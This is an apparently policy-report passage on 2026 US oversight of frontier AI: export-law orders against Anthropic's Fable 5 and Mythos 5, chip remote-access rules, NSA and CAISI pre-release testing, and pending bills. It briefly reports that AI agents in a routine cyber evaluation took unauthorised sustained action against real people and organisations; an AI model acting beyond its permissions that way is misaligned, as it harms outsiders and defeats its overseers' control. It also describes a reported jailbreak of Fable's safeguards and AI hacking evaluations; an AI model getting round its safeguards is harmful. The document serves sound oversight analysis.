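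Supporters can answer that the bill targets foreign organisations of concern and their suppliers of false accounts, so an American graduate student who distils a model for a thesis has little to fear. She could still be affected if she builds on an open model from a Chinese laboratory that the president later sanctions. The experts propose a narrower definition requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities, with explicit protection for open-source and safety research. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. These changes would do little to limit the government, because the campaigns that Anthropic described would meet both parts of the definition.

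## Can export law control an AI model or access to it?

A customer who uses an AI model over the internet receives answers, while the model stays on the developer's computers. Export law mainly covers things that pass from one party to another, so it fits the transfer of model weights much better than the use of a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export law to cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. It withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court ruled on whether the order was legal.

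### Items, licences and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the design drawings for a chip.

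Sensitive items have an Export Control Classification Number, a code that helps show where an exporter needs a licence. Items without a code can go to most countries without a licence, but an exporter may still need one because of who will receive the item or what they will do with it. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

Something can count as an export without leaving the country. If a company in Seattle gives controlled chip designs to one of its own Indian engineers, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Sharing them with US citizens or permanent residents does not count. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that computers run.

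BIS normally changes its rules by publishing a regulation. It can also send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

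### The category that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It created category 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. The count included later fine-tuning but not the collection of training data, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains.

The category covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the category also excluded closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open ones. An adversary would gain little from a model worse than one it could download for free.

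Developers would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have presumed approval for 18 friendly destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refusal for all others, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also warned cloud companies about helping certain foreign-based firms train models of this size.

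In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally did so on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly about chips that removes the worldwide licence requirement. BIS kept a few parts of the old rule but not 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list therefore no longer has a category for model weights. A developer can probably send secret weights to most countries without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use makes one necessary.

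Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, the control might have missed some very capable models. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same ability, so a newer model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could match a covered one.

California and New York use the same threshold in their laws on frontier developers. This problem affects those laws less, because a company with enough revenue is covered once it has trained one model above the threshold. 4E091 covered only the individual models that exceeded it.

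### Eighteen days in June

According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen trusted organisations access to Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In June the company released Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduces a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say what had prompted the order. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

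The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access in the middle of an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

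The apparent trigger was a jailbreak. Amazon had told the government that its researchers might have found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to a news report on Rep. Sam Liccardo's website. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious the discovery was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that a demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws, and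 that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. Outsiders could not judge which account was right without the government's evidence.

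After two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly relented. A letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5, the model most customers had been using.

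On 30 June a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Users worldwide regained access from 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

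Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Collecting this data would let it obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but millions of people would have to give the company more personal data.

### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It authorises interim controls and lists, as an example, informing a person that they need a licence. This supports the government's position.

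However, the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section, which involves several departments and public comment. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but asking whether a broad field should count is not the same as identifying two particular models.

Four members of the House, two from each party, raised this problem on 18 June. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what basis it claimed for skipping it. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

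The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for finding such a risk. But Lutnick's order also covered people with no apparent link to those bodies, such as a nurse in Norway and a Canadian programmer in San Jose.

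The government could defend this breadth by pointing to the word "diversion". According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories had already reached its models through false accounts. A ban on users who admit to being in China would therefore stop very few of them. This is a reasonable argument about enforcement, but it would also justify restricting Americans, who can resell access to a foreign agent. The order left Americans free to use the models. If the chance of a false identity were enough to cover every foreigner, the list of countries in section 744.22 would have no purpose. Mayer Brown says that a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

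### What would BIS be controlling?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that an export control on AI might cover.

| What BIS controls | Whom the control affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives a copy, including foreign staff who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get them | BIS must connect each kind of answer to an item it already controls |
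| Any use of the model | All foreign users | BIS has long said that remote use of software is not an export |

Export law fits a model's weights best, because a foreign researcher who can open the weights file has received something very like a secret blueprint. But a control limited to weights would not have restricted Fable's customers, and it would have denied access to the weights to some of the Anthropic staff who could have fixed the jailbreak.

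A model's answers are a less obvious candidate for export control. The regulations define technology partly as information needed to develop or use another controlled item, and they already control some software for breaking into computers. A detailed answer on how to build such software might therefore count as technology. Lutnick did not make this argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models but not the controlled items they would help anyone develop.

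Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but it was not written with systems like Claude in mind.

The essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. This seems optimistic for a closed model like Fable, which hundreds of millions of people could use but none could download. The exception would suit an open model much better, so BIS would struggle to control one after its release.

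### Is using a model over the internet an export?

BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using someone else's computer remotely is generally not an export. The industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under them, a company can let foreigners use software on its American server if they can't download it and don't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. A person typing questions into Fable fits this description closely.

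Export law is also difficult to apply to foreigners inside the United States, because a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, design or code.

The department's best reply would probably be that access to a model arguably gives a laboratory some of the technology too, because the laboratory can use the model's answers to train a rival, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the original source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Given that, it is hard to see why the possibility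 of distillation should make access to a model a transfer of its technology.

The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is persuasive but imperfect, because distillation can be cheap and automatic while reverse engineering is slow. Still, the White House has acknowledged that distilled models do not match the performance of the originals. If access to a model counted as an export because it allows distillation, almost every commercial AI service would also be an export, since a determined customer can distil any model that answers questions.

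Other laws would not have solved the government's problem. The Treasury can restrict services to foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using that act to regulate "informational materials", such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers may qualify.

### The government's defence and its critics

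Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When members pressed him on who did the evaluation, he said this was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named CAISI.

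Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy Departments had not reviewed the letter. Those departments review licence applications, but he said an is-informed letter does not need the same process. That may be true of most such letters, but it does not answer the lawmakers' question about section 4817, which has its own process for identifying new technologies.

He also made clear that BIS might do this again. According to S&P Global, he told members that companies now know BIS can restrict a model's spread if its developer does not take part in the voluntary review set up by Executive Order 14409.

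The strongest case for the order is that Anthropic could switch its models back on, whereas an export that should not have happened is usually impossible to reverse. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice when officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking tools. Officials can stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

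Anthropic also bears some responsibility for the government's fears. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release, and that the security researcher Peter Girnus said the company had in effect written the legal case against itself.

Critics answered that the order did little to reduce the danger. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, an attacker could use it instead. Hoefer calls this an "incremental-risk" test, which measures how much a model adds to what adversaries can already do. The alternative is a "capability-based" test, which depends only on whether the model has a dangerous ability. Officials can apply that test more easily, and they don't have to wait until the ability has spread. But it could cover nearly every frontier model.

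The department never said which test it was using. Applying the capability test consistently would have meant restricting GPT-5.5 as well, if Anthropic was right about what that model could do. If the department was using the incremental test, it should have been able to say what Fable added. Because it did not explain its reasoning, people could suspect a grudge, especially as the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme hawkishness.

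The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects the whole approach, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers. The argument is good for open models but weaker for Fable, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and both models were offline within hours.

The complaint about process is harder to answer. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear procedures. A published standard would have given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before releasing Fable.

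### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, saying the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

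According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and that the model and its answers were informational materials. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

The case would have been hard to win even with good arguments about the meaning of "export". The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for asking a court to review an agency's decision. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was hasty or badly explained.

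No judge decided these questions. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published on 31 July by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

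The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on. It may also be reluctant to seek one, because Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer.

### Controlling the chips instead

The Chinese company Moonshot relies on computing power overseas, and until November 2026 export rules did little to stop such arrangements. A company in Beijing needed a licence to buy the best American chips, but it could rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this gap on 19 November. In an unusual remark, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

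The rule restricts the sale of chips to foreign data centres, which is clearly an export, without classifying the rental of chips over the internet as one. Exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries anywhere. BIS will decide applications case by case.

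Suppose a Norwegian data centre orders 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and plans to rent half of them to the Oslo office of a Chinese company. The seller needs a licence, even though no chip or user is in China. If the data centre bought the chips for Norwegian customers and decided a year later to rent half to the Chinese company's office, the data centre itself would need a licence first. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every few years.

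The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. BIS counts data centres that work as a single network as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

At 16-bit precision, that much hardware could perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at full speed. If a training run achieved 40 per cent of that speed, a customer just under the limit would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the old threshold for 4E091. Reaching 10^25 would take a little over a year. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs but not smaller ones, which will produce more capable models as training methods improve. A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres, although training one model that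 way is hard.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. But the chips that run them can also do other work, so a data centre will need to know what its customer is running.

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in those countries.

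Enforcement will be difficult, because a data centre's customer list is harder to inspect than a shipment of chips. Before the rule came out, BIS had asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Companies may also dispute BIS's statements in the rule about the legality of some earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "contestable assertions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

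Because the rule works through exports, it apparently does not cover chips that never leave the United States, so a Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia would seem to fall outside it. The rule also does not settle whether using Claude or another American model from abroad is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

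### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items under its control. BIS could then require a licence for renting chips remotely, instead of having to rely on controls on their sale.

Opponents of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since otherwise the House would have had no reason to pass it. The inference is sensible, but a court might give it little weight, because legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power an agency already has, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the law.

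The bill would also leave part of the June dispute open. It would help the department argue that using a model over the internet can require a licence, but BIS would still have to show that the model is an item under the regulations and justify a worldwide ban under a provision about military intelligence in a few countries. A published standard would also become more important, because BIS could apply the new power over remote access to many cloud services besides AI.

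The Senate has little time left to act on the bill. If it has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

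## How does the government examine a powerful model before release?

Federal testing of powerful models before release is voluntary. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual companies. Executive Order 14409 created a newer scheme, in which the NSA has a central role, for models that are unusually good at hacking. No federal law requires developers to join either scheme, and the White House does not appear to have published the terms of the newer one.

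### What the models can do

Officials became more concerned in spring 2026, after models began to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The best-known was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected organisations.

Much of the detailed public evidence comes from CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is the capture-the-flag challenge, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

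Such challenges test one skill at a time, but an attack on a real company can take dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step route to full control that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the route. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

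The simulated network was an easy target because it had no staff looking for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten attempts. An inspector who examines a model only once, early in development, can therefore badly underestimate the version customers receive.

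AISI also tracks progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that, for tasks the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. At the faster rate, tasks become almost six times as long in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. AISI now needs harder tasks to measure the best models, and anyone who maintains a secret government benchmark will too.

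Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to thirteen).

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of model use to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of them with the same budget. A high count can therefore result from a large budget rather than a large advance in ability. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

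### How long the lead lasts

Foreign developers also make such models. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July.

In one of their tests, models tried to turn 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, into working exploits. The most serious result was being able to run any code on the target, which Kimi K3 never achieved. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. CAISI and AISI had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

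On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its July average was slightly above that of Claude Opus 4.6 and well below that of the first version of Mythos Preview. In a separate comparison, AISI found that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

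Given these results, any review of American models can give defenders some months to fix their systems before attackers have a similar tool, but it cannot keep the ability away from attackers for long.

### The review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".

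The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The choice makes some sense, because the NSA knows how foreign states attack networks and can compare a model with techniques that civilian testers may never see. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. It may therefore want to use a powerful hacking model as well as guard against one, and the order does not separate the two roles.

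A developer can ask for a decision on whether a model is covered while it is still under development. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get a model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, a full review would have to start by 30 January. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this review.

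Developers and officials then choose the trusted partners together. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might get access to covered models. Early access has commercial value, since a security company that gets a model a month before its rivals can offer its customers better protection. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the government now has a say in who gets this advantage.

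An earlier draft, which Trump did not sign, would have set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. AISI estimates that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that is about right, it grows by about 55 per cent in 90 days and 16 per cent in 30, so a 90-day wait could have erased much of a new model's lead over its competitors.

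The shorter period makes thorough testing harder. In AISI's simulations, Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so testers with little time or computing power may miss what a patient attacker would find. The order does not specify whether a developer should submit a model again after improving it.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the review as the legal basis for requiring licences, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

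### Who takes part

The agencies finished the framework for developers by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this two days later but did not describe the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

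The White House had not released the framework as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and does not appear to have released it since. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants it published. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. This omission is strange because nobody can recall an open model if someone finds a problem with it.

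The government has not said which companies take part. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name any participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The order provides for government access only to covered models, so examining every new model would require developers to agree to more than the order describes.

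When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October, it said it was voluntarily giving the government early access to the model, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It first released Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. This sequence resembles the one in the order, but it does not prove that the NSA had classed Argon as a covered model.

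### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's testing predates the order and covers more kinds of risk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. This lets testers see what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, without spending weeks on jailbreaks. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

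The agreements apply to national security risks in general, but the order's classified benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that gave dangerous help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might therefore never count as covered under the order. CAISI could still test it, but only if the developer had an agreement. Meta was not among the five companies above.

The two schemes also overlap. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. But under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, and the agencies that designed the review only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. A company whose model is good at hacking may therefore have to satisfy both CAISI and the NSA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not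 provide for public reporting of test results, so the public may learn no more from CAISI's tests than from the NSA's.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

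The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December after meeting the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists each company's promises.

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
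| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers how a company runs itself, while CAISI and the NSA examine particular models. An auditor could discover, for instance, that managers had ignored their safety team's warning against a release, which a test of the finished model would not reveal.

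The companies will hire their own auditors, though, and an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, and the five commitments don't include publishing their findings. The deadline for each company to put its minimum standards in place is a month after the deadline for hiring its auditor. If a company writes those standards itself, it can set them at a level it already meets.

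Even so, outside audits go further than the Defense Department's current policy for most contractors, since it suspended their independent cybersecurity assessments in July. The FTC might also treat a company's broken promises as deception. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting, so he knows exactly what the companies promised. But he might hesitate to sue over an accord that the president presents as a success.

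### Is voluntary review enough?

Voluntary review is quick to set up. The agencies had a framework two months after Trump signed the order, and Congress would probably have taken much longer to pass a licensing law.

It also keeps developers cooperative. Testers learn most when a developer gives them a model without safeguards and engineers who will explain how to get the best performance from it. A company would have less reason to provide either if it feared the government might block its product.

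The secrecy is harder to defend. Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which techniques worry the NSA. These reasons do not apply to the framework, which is not classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order's classified benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. A US start-up may be unable to tell whether its model is close to the threshold. Outsiders also cannot check whether the NSA treats a company that has quarrelled with the Pentagon the same as its competitors.

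AISI and CAISI have published the design of their tests, the scores and the main weaknesses without revealing the solutions. The NSA could at least publish the kinds of ability it measures, how many models it has found to be covered and the procedure for disputing a decision.

A company can also decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap, along with overly narrow criteria and overly short reviews. Companies that participate may have to answer probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attempts to break it. A leading American developer would still find it risky to refuse, because the Commerce Department has shown that it can cut off a developer's foreign customers overnight. That pressure may be effective, but it leaves companies without a rule for how much cooperation is enough. It also does nothing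 about a company like Moonshot, which has little reason to show its models to the NSA.

The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of models and data on cyber threats. The danger depends on what developers hand over. If testers use a model on the developer's own servers, a thief cannot steal its weights from the government, but a report on which attacks the model can carry out would still be valuable to the thief. The order calls for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders but does not set a standard for it.

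Testing can cause harm even if nobody steals anything. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It has since tightened the security of its tests. American agencies will need staff and secure computers to avoid similar accidents, but the order relies on existing budgets.

### What Congress might do instead

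Members of Congress have made three major proposals for mandatory oversight, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposals differ in when the regulator could intervene and how closely it would monitor developers.

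| Proposal | Power over models | Evaluators and other duties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Can block a dangerous model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Must approve an advanced model before its release | Evaluations as part of the new system |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Can block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

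The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence that Trump's order rules out. Developers would have to take part and wait for approval before releasing a model. Officials may be too slow to approve models, especially if they have few staff, because they are blamed much more for approving a model that later causes harm than for delaying a harmless one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the regulator objected. This would be faster, but the regulator would need to know about a dangerous model in time, because blocking it after its weights are public would achieve little. Without binding standards, developers might also struggle to predict what the regulator would consider dangerous.

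The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside companies, where they could see a model while the developer was still training it or using it internally. They would be less likely to miss a late improvement like the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Federal examiners already work inside the largest American banks. But examiners who spend years in one company can come to share its outlook, and the government would have to compete with AI developers for people who understand the models.

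None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so they conflict with the administration's campaign against separate state rules. Skadden suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Congress could, for example, keep the NSA's benchmark and require developers to submit any model likely to reach the threshold, without giving officials a general power of approval. That would cover companies that decline to take part voluntarily, but it would be fair only if developers knew roughly where the threshold was.

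AI models could improve substantially before any new law takes effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the trend that AISI estimated in February continued over those 18 months, which AISI does not predict, the best models would end the period able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long as those they could complete when the act passed.

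## What follows when AI is used in a cyberattack?

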